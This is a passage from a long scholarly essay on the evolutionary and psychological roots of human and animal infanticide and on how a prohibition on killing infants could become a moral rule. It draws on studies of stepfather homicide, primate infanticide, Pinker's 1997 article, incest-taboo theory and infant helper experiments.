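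Trivers pointed out in 1974 that the calculation is different for the child, which carries all of its own genes but shares only half of them with a full sibling. Selection on the child therefore gives each lost sibling half weight. For the famine newborn, the gain of 0.25 exceeds the weighted loss of 0.20 (half of 0.40), so selection favours both a mother who gives up this baby and a baby that does whatever it can to make her keep it. Biologists call this parent–offspring conflict. The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has suggested that human newborns are unusually plump partly because fat signals to the mother that the baby is likely to live.

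The example also shows why selection would favour care that depends on circumstances. Suppose half of all births happen in famines and half in good years. A mother who rears every newborn gains an average of 0.025 surviving children per birth compared with one who abandons them all, because her losses in famines nearly cancel her gains in good years. A mother who rears only the babies born in good years gains 0.10. Over many generations, descendants of mothers who reared only those babies would become much more common, provided that the difference between the mothers was heritable and the signs of a bad year were reliable.

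No mother has to make this calculation. Selection can only work through feelings and habits that respond to cues such as hunger, a weak cry or the absence of anyone to help. These responses may not exactly match a baby's chances of survival, so a woman may feel despair about a baby who would have lived.

### How a mother's commitment grows

Vance and Shackelford (2021) explain why infanticide by mothers looks like a puzzle for evolutionary theory. A woman who kills her baby loses a child who shares half her genes, after putting time and energy into the pregnancy and birth. Hrdy answers, most fully in her 1999 book *Mother Nature*, that selection did not give women an automatic and unconditional love for every child they bear. According to Salon (1999), she holds that female primates, including women, have always had to weigh motherhood against their need to work and to keep their standing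 in the group.

Hrdy thinks the choice is especially hard for human mothers because they can seldom rear a child alone. Children stay dependent for so long that a woman may have several to feed at once. A British Academy essay likewise argues that the need to recruit help from kin has shaped human life histories and societies. Raising a baby is much less of a burden for a woman whose mother and sisters will carry, feed and watch it than for one whose relatives are dead or far away. If Hrdy is right, we should expect a new mother's feelings to depend partly on how much support she has.

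On this account, a mother's attachment grows after the birth, as she nurses and holds the baby. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within hours and then butts other lambs away, but women's attachment isn't limited to such a short period. In 1980, Kay Mordecai Robson and Ramesh Kumar reported on 112 first-time mothers in London, about 40% of whom recalled feeling mainly indifference when they first held their babies. Most came to feel affection within a week. These women lived in a society that told mothers they should love their babies at once, so they are less likely to have exaggerated their indifference, though a painful labour or drugs given during it could explain some of the indifference.

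Hrdy also cites a nineteenth-century maternity hospital in Paris that served poor women likely to abandon their babies. When the women stayed with their infants and nursed them for eight days, the proportion who abandoned them fell from 24% to 10%. The women were no richer after eight days, so Hrdy attributes the change to attachment. This was not a controlled experiment, and pressure from the staff might explain part of the fall. Still, a drop of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mother is either fully attached at birth or never will be.

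This account would explain why the Mardudjara and others killed newborns so soon after birth. It could also explain why so many societies allowed infanticide only within a day or two of birth, although growing attachment can't explain why others allowed it until a child's first cooked meal or first birthday.

### The child's age, the mother's age and the father

Daly and Wilson used police records to test three predictions. Parents should be less likely to kill a child as it grows older. Older mothers should be less likely than younger ones to kill an infant, because they have fewer chances left to have another. And a man should be more dangerous to a child who is not his.

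Canadian records from the 1970s and early 1980s fit the first prediction. Genetic parents killed infants under one far more often than they killed older children, while people outside the family mostly killed teenagers. One-year-olds are nearly as defenceless as newborns but were at much lower risk from their parents, so ease of killing probably doesn't explain the pattern. Much of the danger in the first year comes at the very beginning. Daly and Perry (2022) note in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* that killings of newborns often make up almost half of all killings of children by their parents.

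Young mothers were also over-represented, as Daly and Wilson expected. About nine in ten of the women known to have killed a newborn were 25 or younger, though women of that age had a much smaller share of all births. Daly and Wilson also found that unmarried women bore 12% of Canadian babies between 1977 and 1983 but committed more than half of the 64 killings known to the police in which a mother killed her infant. An infant's risk of being killed by its mother was therefore at least seven times as high if she was unmarried.

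These figures don't show whether the mother's remaining fertile years matter in themselves, because a pregnant teenager is also likely to be poor, inexperienced and afraid of her parents. Some of these hardships are part of the evolutionary explanation, since they make a child harder to rear, but a sociologist would expect them to matter even without Hamilton's theory. The anthropologists Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy found that infanticide also became less common as mothers got older among the Ayoreo, who accepted the practice. So the pattern does not depend on a modern legal system or on the shame of unmarried motherhood in Canada, though the youngest Ayoreo mothers may also have had the least support.

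The prediction about fathers follows from the same arithmetic. If a man is only half sure a baby is his, its gain counts, on average, for half as much in his case. For the good-year newborn in the table, that lowers the gain from 0.60 to 0.30, and if the man's costs are the same as the mother's, selection no longer favours his help. This may partly explain why some societies allowed infanticide after adultery. A stepfather knows the child is not his, so by the same reasoning stepchildren should be at especially high risk.

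Martin Daly and Margo Wilson counted 117 children under five beaten to death by their genetic fathers in England and Wales between 1977 and 1990, and 103 by stepfathers. They estimated that more than 90% of children that age lived with their genetic father and fewer than 1% with a stepfather, and concluded that the risk from stepfathers was well over a hundred times higher. That figure depends heavily on the share of children living with stepfathers. If the share was exactly 1%, the risk was about 80 times higher, and it was more than 100 times higher only if the share was below about 0.8%.

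Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2018), in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, found another problem with the comparison. Police sometimes recorded a killer as a stepfather when he was a boyfriend who lived elsewhere and hardly knew the child. Household surveys count only stepfathers who live with the child, so comparing the two sets of figures makes stepfathers look more dangerous than they are. Using British homicides from 2000 to 2015 and three large family surveys, Nobes and his colleagues first estimated that young stepchildren faced about 16 times the risk that genetic children did. The estimate fell to about six times when they considered only men who lived with the child and allowed for stepfathers tending to be younger.

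They also found no extra risk to stepchildren over four. Relatedness does not easily explain this, because a stepfather is no more related to a ten-year-old than to a toddler. Daly defended the larger estimates in 2022. Nobes (2023) replied in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* that those estimates still took too little account of other differences between the men.

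*Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) covers 174 children killed by their fathers or stepfathers between 1965 and 2009. Compared with children living with both genetic parents, stepchildren were killed at about twice the rate, and children living with a single genetic father at more than five times the rate. Both stepfathers and single fathers had higher rates of violent crime, drug offences and mental illness than fathers in families with two genetic parents. Only 13 of the victims lived with single fathers and 15 with stepfathers, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but being a child's genetic father clearly doesn't guarantee that a man won't kill the child.

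Daly and Wilson think a stepfather is more likely to lose control with a crying or disobedient child because he lacks the affection that restrains a genetic father, and one of Temrin's results does support this. Among the men who killed children, eight of the 15 stepfathers (53%) did so during a conflict with the child, compared with 18% of the fathers in families with two genetic parents and none of the single fathers. The single fathers more often killed during a conflict with the mother, or had a history of mental illness.

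Young stepchildren face a higher risk in all these studies, probably several times higher rather than a hundred times, but nobody has isolated how much of the increase comes from a lack of relatedness. The absolute risk is small. Daly and Perry accept the largest estimates of the relative risk, yet they put the rate at which Canadian stepfathers beat preschool children to death at less than one in 3,000 per year. These men grew up in countries that teach and enforce the prohibition on killing children, so their restraint doesn't show how men who were never taught it would behave.

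### Infanticide in other mammals

Hamilton's reasoning applies to harm as well as help. An animal that kills its own offspring destroys copies of the genes it passed on. Killing an unrelated infant carries no such loss, so selection can favour it even when the killer gains only a small advantage.

Hrdy found such an advantage in the 1970s among the Hanuman langurs of Abu, in India. These monkeys live in troops of several females with one breeding male, whom bachelor males repeatedly try to drive out. According to Daly and Perry, nursing infants soon disappeared whenever a new male took over, and Hrdy or a local informant saw a few of the fatal attacks. A female who loses her infant stops nursing and becomes fertile sooner, so the new male can father offspring before another replaces him. Early critics thought that human disturbance had made the monkeys behave abnormally. But observers of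 several species have since seen males stalk infants and kill them calmly, and Daly and Perry say Hrdy's explanation is no longer seriously disputed.

In 2014, the biologists Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard tested the idea more widely by comparing 260 mammal species, and found reports of infanticide by males in 119. It had evolved mainly where a few males fathered most of the young and held their position only briefly. Lukas told The New York Times (2014) that it generally did not evolve in species whose females give birth once a year, since the male would have to wait for the next season to mate anyway. This is good evidence for the theory, which predicts that males in those species should not kill infants. Van Schaik and Janson point out in *Infanticide by males* that the behaviour is often rare even in species where it occurs.

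Females kill infants too, for different reasons. In a later comparison, Lukas and Huchard found reports of this in 89 of 289 species. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* summarises their results. Infanticide by females was more common in species that live in groups, and the killer's main benefit was probably less competition for her own young, since she seldom killed just for the meat. High relatedness within a group did not reliably protect infants. This is compatible with Hamilton, because close relatives who live together also compete for the same burrows and food, and a female is more closely related to her own young than to her sister's.

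Researchers may have underestimated how often primate females cause infants' deaths. *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates* (Albert, Schiel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 238 publications. Those that used the word "infanticide" reported 135 cases with male killers and 53 with females. Researchers generally used "abuse", "neglect" or "kidnapping" when a female was responsible. When Albert and her colleagues counted all these deaths as infanticide, the difference between the sexes disappeared. But their totals include captive animals and deaths caused by inexperience, so we can't use them to infer how often selection favoured infanticide. A young female who carries off a baby and doesn't know how to feed it may be responding to the same cues that make a mother care for hers.

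Mothers have evolved defences against infanticidal males. When a female mates with several males, any of them that attacks her offspring risks killing his own. Lukas and Huchard found that infanticide tended to disappear in lineages where males evolved large testes, a sign that females mate with many partners. Christopher Opie and colleagues proposed a different defence in 2013. They reconstructed the evolution of 230 primate species and concluded that infanticide by males came before the switch to living in pairs, which suggests that fathers began staying with mothers to guard their young. Lukas and Huchard did not find this pattern across mammals as a whole and regard infanticide as a consequence of how animals live together, not a cause. The two analyses covered different species and classified societies differently, and the disagreement is unresolved.

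Some mothers have a male protector without living in a pair. Among the chacma baboons of Botswana, a female with a newborn often stays close to one particular male, who may be the father. In 1997 Ryne Palombit and colleagues played recordings of a mother's screams to these males and to others. Her companion responded more strongly than other males did, but he largely stopped responding if her infant had died, so he was mainly protecting the infant.

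Daly and Perry accept that infanticide is an adaptation in langurs and lions, but deny that it is one in human stepfathers. Killing stepchildren is not routine in any society, nobody has shown that it increases the killer's number of descendants, and a man suspected of it risks revenge from the child's kin. Stepfathers who kill have often beaten the child for weeks beforehand, which harms a child the couple may go on raising. Daly and Perry see these killings as a harmful by-product of people usually loving their own children more. Most stepfathers invest something in their stepchildren, and in many birds, too, a new mate feeds his predecessor's young, apparently as part of courting their mother.

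### Pinker on mothers who kill newborns

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought this research to a wide audience in November 1997 with a *New York Times Magazine* article titled "Why They Kill Their Newborns". The article followed two recent, heavily reported American cases. A teenager had given birth at her school prom and left the baby dead in a bin, and a young couple had killed their newborn and left the body in a dumpster. Pinker argued that women who kill their newborns are not necessarily mentally ill. He cited the psychiatrist Phillip Resnick, who had found in 1970 that these mothers were commonly not psychotic, depressed or suicidal, whereas mothers who killed older children frequently were.

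Pinker's explanation followed Trivers, Hrdy, and Daly and Wilson. When humans were evolving, a mother with poor prospects might leave more surviving children if she gave up a newborn and tried again later. He wrote that a new mother will "first coolly assess the infant and her current situation" and comes to see the baby as a unique individual only over the next few days. The American girls could have turned to their parents or to couples eager to adopt, but Pinker replied that human emotions still respond to the signals of the tribal past, so a girl who gives birth alone and in secret may feel as if she has no help.

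Morrison (1998), in *Nice Girls Do*, objected that the mother in this theory is cool and calculating, while the girls in Pinker's article are panicked and desperate. These descriptions conflict less than Morrison thinks, because selection can produce a result through panic as easily as through calm judgement. Morrison's stronger objection was to ask why mothers grieve if they have no attachment in the first hours. Pinker himself reported that women in hunter-gatherer societies who gave up a newborn grieved and remembered the child with pain all their lives. That grief is hard to reconcile with his claim that the maternal feelings of a girl like those in his article are "set at zero". Hrdy's version, in which attachment starts weak and grows, fits the evidence better.

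The explanation is also too imprecise to settle individual cases. Fear of angry parents, ignorance and months of denying the pregnancy might be enough to explain why a teenager kills her baby, without any inherited response to isolation. As Morrison noted, one of these two young women had the baby's father with her. Population data can support the claim that young and unsupported mothers are more likely to kill their newborns, but they can't show why a particular mother did.

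Most of the anger was about what Pinker seemed to excuse. The columnist Michael Kelly, quoted in the Catholic League's *Twenty-Five Years After Roe*, wrote that the *Times* had come out "for killing babies". First Things' *Infanticide for Beginners* attacked even the word "neonaticide" as a euphemism that made the killing easier to contemplate. But Pinker had written that killing a baby is immoral, which he later quoted back at his critics, and that to understand is not necessarily to forgive. An evolutionary explanation of why women kill their newborns does not imply that doing so is permissible. If it did, the same reasoning would excuse a man who, like a male langur, killed another male's infant because his ancestors had gained by it.

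The critics had a stronger case against a second argument in the article, which had little to do with evolution. Pinker suggested that juries treat these mothers leniently because people are unsure whether a newborn is a full person. He then listed traits that some philosophers think a right to life requires, such as the ability to make plans and to dread death, and said that newborns have them no more than mice do. He also said that any boundary before birth was hard to locate and that birth itself was biologically arbitrary. Morrison concluded that this left only a boundary after birth. In a letter answering another critic, the columnist John Ellis, Pinker had already denied proposing one, and in the article he said he expected the law to keep birth as the boundary. Still, he had given readers reasons to doubt that boundary and no equally strong reason to keep it.

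Pinker's inference from lenient juries is also weak. If jurors were lenient because they thought a newborn's life counted for less, they should be equally lenient towards a father or a stranger who killed one. Morrison used a similar example, a bystander annoyed by the crying, to argue that Pinker's view would excuse far too much. English law limits the lesser offence of infanticide to the baby's mother. This suggests that the leniency is a response to her exhaustion and distress, and jurors can be lenient for that reason without doubting that the baby had a full right to live.

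### What an untaught parent would feel

A woman brought up without moral precepts would therefore probably become deeply attached to a child she had nursed for a few months, and would risk a great deal to protect it. The child would be much less safe on the day of birth, especially if the mother was young, hungry or alone. Her sister and mother might plead with her to spare the baby, because they are related to it too, but in a famine they would also have reason to worry about her other children.

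She would probably also feel some tenderness towards other people's babies. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that large eyes, round cheeks and other infant features make adults more caring and less aggressive. Albert and her colleagues mention primate females that have adopted infants of another species. Selection seems to have made people respond to babies in general, but most strongly to their own. Darwin thought morality began with such feelings. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, shows that he traced it to the social instincts, especially "parental and filial affections", and denied that it grew out of self-interest.

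But if this woman sees a neighbour carry a healthy newborn into the bush and come back without it, she may feel sorry for the baby, or relieved that there will be one fewer child to feed. Neither Hamilton's rule nor her love for her own child leads her to think that the neighbour was obliged to keep the baby, or that the rest of the camp should blame the neighbour for leaving it.

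## How care for one's own child could become a rule for everyone

Love for one's own child is a natural tendency in Locke's sense, not knowledge of a duty that everyone has. Some of the most careful work on how a tendency might become a rule is about the taboo on sex between brothers and sisters.

### The incest taboo as a test case

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together come to feel sexual aversion to one another. Most such children are siblings, so the aversion prevents inbreeding, and Westermarck thought it also produced the incest taboo. In *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, the philosopher Cofnas (2020) builds on objections by two earlier writers to argue that this explanation of the taboo fails.

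The philosopher Bernard Williams raised what he called the representation problem in 1983. People feel a sexual aversion towards childhood companions, related or not, but the incest taboo covers siblings, even those who grew up apart. If the aversion had turned directly into a rule, the rule would forbid sex between childhood companions. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf added the moralization problem. The taboo applies to everyone, but a person's aversion to sex with their own sibling doesn't by itself give them a reason to care what other people do with theirs.

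Cofnas doubts that people naturally support rules in favour of what they strongly want. If nearly everyone already wants to do something, there is little point in a rule that requires it. A society may also restrict something because people strongly want to do it. Most people want to favour their relatives, for example, yet many societies have rules against some kinds of favouritism. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, these include all nomadic forager societies.

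Westermarck suggested how the aversion to incest could become a rule. People who feel disgust at the thought of committing incest themselves would also feel it when they heard of incest between others, and would then condemn it. But disgust seems to produce little condemnation by itself. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word and then gave them a story about a student who picked discussion topics that everyone would enjoy. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, participants rated the student's conduct at 2.7 when the story did not contain the word and 14 when it did, which is still close to "not wrong at all".

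Israeli kibbutzim offered a more direct test. Children there traditionally ate, slept and showered in groups of about 15 unrelated peers. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed people raised this way in 2012. If Westermarck was right, those who had lived longest with their peers should have been the most opposed to sex between members of any such group. Lieberman and Lobel found no such pattern when they asked directly how wrong it was. In another survey, people ranked ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10), and those who had lived longer with peers of the opposite sex did rank sex between classmates as somewhat more wrong. But its average rank was 8.86, less wrong than speeding on the highway (6.66). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76.

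Cofnas concludes that nobody has found a mechanism that turns this aversion into moral condemnation. But the kibbutz evidence may be too weak to support this conclusion. He cites interviews by Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai in which more than half of former kibbutz children recalled strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion. If most of them felt little aversion, their mild opinions are poor evidence of whether strong aversion would lead to moral condemnation.

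Cofnas prefers the theory that people noticed the effects of inbreeding. In a small band, a disabled child could be a burden on everyone, so each member had a reason to object when others had sex likely to produce one. The anthropologist William Durham found that people in 20 of the 60 cultures he looked at said incest produced unhealthy offspring. This theory has no moralization problem, because it starts from people's interest in what others do.

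### The same problems with infants

Cofnas's main case is incest. He does not discuss infanticide, but we can apply both of his problems to it. His closest example is parental love. A father's instinct is to help his own children, and if he cares at all what other people want, he should want them to prefer his children to theirs. That is very different from thinking that all parents must look after their own children. By the same reasoning, a mother's love would lead her to insist that nobody may kill her baby, but not to object if the neighbours killed theirs.

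The representation problem also applies here. Parents become attached in response to cues such as a round face, a strong cry and weeks of nursing. The prohibition covers every infant, including a premature baby with a weak cry whose mother has not yet held it. If people had turned their feelings into a rule, it would protect only the babies they had grown fond of. Societies that protected a child only after its naming or first nursing had a rule close to this.

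In another respect the problem is less serious here than it was for incest. Cofnas finds it puzzling that early humans picked out siblings as an important category when many people were as close to unrelated playmates as to their siblings. But he accepts that birth is conspicuous and that people would easily have recognised mothers and their offspring, so we don't need a special explanation of how people came to have the idea of a baby.

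Something like Westermarck's mechanism is also more plausible for infanticide than for incest. Someone who sees a stranger attack a baby may feel some of the horror they would feel if the baby were their own. This is sympathy for a victim, whereas disgust at incest between willing adults involves no victim. It also makes the bystander want the attacker to stop, so it already concerns other people's conduct. But the bystander can want the attack to stop without thinking that the attacker is doing wrong. We would want a leopard to drop a child, but we wouldn't blame the leopard. And when the killer is a starving mother, the bystander may feel sorry for her too.

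It is unclear whether people are born with even this much sympathy. The psychologist Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, cites a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at a recording of their own crying than at another newborn's. She infers that babies learn to cry along with others because they have so often heard crying while they were upset themselves. But *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, by Geraci, Surian and colleagues, cites other studies in which newborns were more distressed by another baby's cry than by their own. Until someone reconciles these findings, we can't confidently use newborns' crying as evidence either way.

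Heyes also describes a 1982 experiment on adults. During a game, people repeatedly saw someone grimace while they themselves were smiling, or the reverse. After only 16 such trials, they were more likely than others to smile at a grimace. If a few minutes of experience can reverse such a response, a society might also weaken people's sympathy for newborns, although the experiment doesn't show that the change lasted.

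### An inborn moral grammar

If feelings don't turn into rules by themselves, people might also be born with some rules. In the 2000s the legal scholar John Mikhail and the biologist Marc Hauser proposed that humans have a universal moral grammar, an inborn set of principles for judging acts. They modelled it on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with the basic principles of language. Inborn moral principles would apply to everyone's conduct from the start, so there would be no need to explain how feelings turn into rules.

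Their argument depends on the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that children know more than they could have learned from the evidence around them. Hauser, Mikhail and their colleagues gave moral dilemmas to thousands of people online. More than eight in ten thought it permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, but little more than one in ten thought the same of pushing a man in front of the train to save five. Most people could not state a principle that explained the difference.

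Mikhail thinks they were still following a principle that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Parents who can't state the principle can't have taught it in words. He adds that three- and four-year-olds already consider intentions when they judge an action, and that legal systems everywhere seem to prohibit murder, though they differ over justifications and excuses.

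Even if Mikhail is right about murder, his theory implies little about newborns. Greek and Roman cities punished murder but allowed exposure, because they didn't count exposure as murder. If each society has to decide for itself whose killing counts as murder and which excuses to accept, people in Hilarion's Alexandria could have had the same inborn principles as people in a modern city and still allowed parents to expose unwanted girls.

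Critics also think children have far more evidence than the argument allows, including the emotional training that Prinz describes. Prinz says that none of our biological predispositions "qualify as moral rules without cultural elaboration", and Cofnas (2020) quotes this with approval in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*.

Shaun Nichols and his colleagues showed in 2016 how a child could learn, without being told, that a rule forbids doing something but not failing to prevent it. Suppose adults often scold a child for breaking things but never for failing to stop another child from breaking them. If the rule were "don't let things get broken", the child would expect to be scolded sometimes for failing to step in. The longer this doesn't happen, the more reasonable it is for the child to conclude that the rule covers only their own actions. Nichols and his colleagues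 looked at recordings of parents talking to young children and found that the parents' objections were almost always about something the child had done.

A child could learn the limits of a rule about babies in the same way. A girl who sees adults furious when someone harms a named baby, but calm when a newborn disappears before being named, could work out without being told that the rule applies only after naming. This explains how she could learn a detailed rule from her elders, but not where they got it.

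Chandra Sripada proposed a middle position in 2008. He argued that moral rules are easier to learn than grammar because adults can state most of them and often do. In his view, people are born with biases instead of rules. These biases make some rules easier to remember or care about, so those rules become common over many generations. This would explain why norms around the world cluster around a few themes but differ in detail, a pattern he observed with Stephen Stich.

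Nichols found some evidence for such a bias in the history of manners. He took the rules in a 1530 etiquette book by the Dutch scholar Erasmus and checked which ones people still follow. Rules against disgusting acts had survived better than the others. A rule protecting babies might have a similar advantage, because a baby's suffering upsets almost everyone.

The bias theory fits the ethnographic record better than moral grammar does. If people readily accept rules against things that upset them, they should be more willing to accept a rule protecting a baby they know than one protecting a baby nobody has seen, and this is roughly the pattern across societies. But the theory doesn't predict precisely when a harsh winter or a fear of witches will outweigh the bias. It also assumes that someone has already proposed the rule.

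### Babies who prefer helpers

Another possibility is that people care from infancy about how others treat one another, a concern that parental love does not provide. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a shape with eyes that kept trying to climb a hill. Sometimes another shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third shape pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, nearly all the babies reached for the helper. They had gained nothing from its help, so they seemed to be judging how it had treated someone else.

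Critics noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and suggested that babies just liked the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, ran experiments that separated the bouncing from the helping. She concluded that the preference for the helper depended on the climber looking towards its goal, which made clear what it was trying to do.

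Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing these results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a 2011 puppet show in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third blocks the attempt, and did not find a reliable preference for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin and found that infants chose the helper and the hinderer equally often. Heyes cites a count in which only 37% of experiments by other researchers found the preference.

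The largest test is *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), in which 37 laboratories on five continents jointly repeated the hill experiment. They analysed data from 567 infants and found no preference for the helper. In a control condition with a lifeless object as the climber, about 56% of infants chose the shape that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

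Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, argue that the preference is real when all the studies are taken together. But one of the meta-analyses they cite is from 2018, too early to include the multi-laboratory result. In their own experiments, which tested 141 babies online, 11-month-olds did look longer at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet behaved differently once in five times, the babies no longer showed a reliable preference. Real people are usually even less consistent, and a father might be gentle with four children but leave the fifth outdoors to die.

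Geraci and colleagues tested much younger babies, showing five-day-old newborns two videos side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. The newborns looked longer at the helping video. A control group watched the same movements with a lifeless ball as the climber and showed no preference. The researchers later repeated the main experiment with the same result, but the lead author had to move to another university before she could repeat the control.

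| Study | Age | Display | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | 6 and 10 months | Hill | 26 of 28 reached for the helper |
| Hamlin and Wynn, 2011 | 9 months | Box | 75% reached for the helper |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | Hill | 16 of 32 reached for the helper |
| *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* | 5½–10½ months | Hill | 49% reached for the helper |
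| Geraci and colleagues | 5 days | Slope | 14 of 18 looked longer at helping, in each of two experiments |

The newborn study matters most for the uninformed agent, because nobody can have taught a five-day-old much about helping. If larger studies confirm its result, we will have good reason to think that babies notice the difference between helping and hindering without being taught. But looking time doesn't show whether babies approve of what they see, just as it didn't for the chimpanzees that watched films of infanticide.

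Babies who do prefer the helper might not be judging whether it is good, either. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises the possibility that they take helping as a sign that one character cares about another. They would then be learning who is close to whom, which is useful to a small child and requires no view about how anyone ought to behave.

Older babies have also had time to learn from their families. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* describes evidence linking caregivers' encouragement and praise early in a child's second year to how much the child helps others. A toddler who helps a stranger may therefore have been taught to help rather than be following an inborn rule. Also, no baby in these experiments watched anyone kill or abandon an infant, so a preference for helpers would still fall far short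 of a prohibition on killing infants.

### Bystanders with a stake in the child

Chimpanzees might show how far concern for infants can go without verbal teaching. The chimpanzees in the video experiment looked at the infanticide film for a long time, but it did not generally agitate them more than the other films did. Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues suggested that chimpanzees may recognise such an attack as a violation but react emotionally only when it happens in their own group. The experiment can't test this, because all the animals on the screen were strangers.

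In their earlier paper, Rudolf von Rohr, Burkart and van Schaik proposed that chimpanzees' unusual tolerance of infants might be a "proto social norm". They meant that individual animals may have something like moral emotions about the treatment of infants but can't combine them into an expectation that the group shares. If they are right, chimpanzees lack the shared rule that we would have to explain to solve the moralization problem.

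Humans raise children differently from chimpanzees. A chimpanzee mother rarely lets anyone else hold her newborn during its first months. In 1987 Edward Tronick and his colleagues reported that babies among the Efe, foragers in the Congo basin, spent about 40% of their time in contact with people other than their mothers at three weeks old, and about 60% at 18 weeks.

Shared care gives many adults an interest in what happens to each baby. A grandmother who has carried a child every day for four months has become attached to it, and she may count on it to fetch water for her when she is old. If the mother wants to abandon the child, the grandmother has her own reasons to object, and so does the aunt who has nursed it. Once several adults object, they can threaten to withhold food or help, and the mother has to take their expectations into account. A rule could plausibly start to bind parents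 this way without any general principle about infants.

But adults who share the work of raising children also have a reason to limit that work. In Cofnas's preferred theory of the incest taboo, people object to other people's incest because they don't want the burden of a disabled child. The same concern could lead them to press a mother to give up a disabled newborn, or a second twin in a famine. Among the Netsilik, it was often the husband or an older relative who decided that a baby should die. Giving other adults a stake in each infant therefore protects healthy babies whom the group expects to keep, but it can make other babies less safe than if only their mothers decided.

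Cofnas's broader theory of morality, which draws on Boehm, leads to a similar result. He argues that from early in human history, majority coalitions in each band deliberately imposed rules that served the common good. People enforce rules that suit their interests, which depend partly on their inborn desires. He thinks all societies have restricted indiscriminate violence within the group, and that over hundreds of thousands of years this has made people innately ready to accept such restrictions.

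Nobody can observe the politics of bands that lived so long ago, and Boehm relied heavily on accounts of recent foragers. If Cofnas is right, however, we should expect untaught people to object quickly to a man who kills babies indiscriminately. They might not object to a mother who quietly leaves one newborn in the bush, because her killing is not indiscriminate. The coalition also may not regard the newborn as one of the group, and infants cannot join the coalition to argue that they belong.

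### Imitation and punishment

People readily treat common behaviour as a rule, even when nobody has strong feelings about it. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed young children a game they called "daxing". When a puppet played it differently, three-year-olds protested and told the puppet how it ought to be done, although they had no instinct about daxing and nothing to lose if the puppet did it wrong.

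Sripada and Stich propose that people have a psychological system that identifies the local group's rules and makes people want to follow them and punish those who don't. If so, the moralization problem has a solution that doesn't depend on parental love. Children would learn to condemn infanticide the way they learned to object to incorrect daxing. The same process could also lead them to condemn a mother for keeping a baby.

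Some societies did enforce such a rule. Nineteenth-century missionaries in Calabar, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, reported that people killed newborn twins and drove out their mothers. Missionaries had a motive to dwell on such customs, but later writers also recorded twin killing among other peoples of the region.

A mother of twins in a village with this rule may badly want to keep them, but if she does, her family will lose its home and its friends. A neighbour who thinks the rule cruel still won't hide her, because the others would then shun the neighbour too. Children who grow up there see everybody obey and do the same. If the village instead drove out anyone who killed a twin, the fear of exile, the reluctance to help an offender and the tendency to copy the majority would preserve that rule just as well. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1992 that punishment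 can stabilise almost any behaviour, provided that people also punish those who fail to punish.

Imitation and punishment can therefore explain why a rule lasts but not why a society first had it. Boyd and Richerson's followers usually stress that people choose whom to copy, for example the successful or the majority. Cofnas objects that powerful groups have often imposed moral rules by force, regardless of what people wanted to copy. If rules spread mainly by imitation, a few admired parents who kept their twins might change the custom of killing them, but if a coalition of elders imposes the rules, someone has to persuade or overpower the elders.

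The two opposite rules may not be equally stable, though. Cofnas thinks that rules are more likely to meet resistance when they frustrate many people's evolved impulses. Parents everywhere would furiously resist a rule ordering them to kill their two-year-olds, but a rule ordering them to kill twins at birth affects few families, and at a time when attachment may still be weak. A complete ban on killing infants also frustrates some people, mainly mothers who feel unable to raise another child. But they are few at any one time and often young, poor and alone, so they would find it hard to overturn the ban.

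### Whether moral thinking is itself learned

Sripada and Stich think the system for acquiring norms is largely inborn. Heyes has argued that several abilities that look inborn, including language and understanding other minds, are "cognitive gadgets" that children build with information from other people. She asks whether morality is a gadget too but has not found an answer. She blames this partly on psychologists who assume that anything that appears early in life must be inborn, although babies learn very fast.

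She separates learning about other people from learning from them. A child learns about faces by looking at people, and those people needn't know anything about how faces are recognised. Learning from others means acquiring a competence they already have, so a child can't learn to read aloud from people who can't read.

Adults can pass on a norm without intending to teach it. Heyes writes that norms can "leak" out of people through their emotional reactions. Suppose a boy picks up his baby sister by one arm and sees his aunt's face change. Even if she says nothing, he learns from her reaction that other people object to handling a baby roughly. He could not have learned that by watching babies, though he might have found out by himself that they cry when people handle them that way.

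This makes it much harder to say what an untaught child would be like. Parents who never stated a moral rule would still gasp, frown and smile, and their children would learn their rules from these reactions. Children would pick up no norms only in a group where even the adults had none. If morality is a gadget, the first generation of such a group would have feelings about babies and know what harms them, but would have no ready-made way of thinking that killing them is forbidden. Later generations might develop one, as people must once have done, but nobody knows how long that would take or how similar it would be to ours.

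### Cooperation in 60 societies

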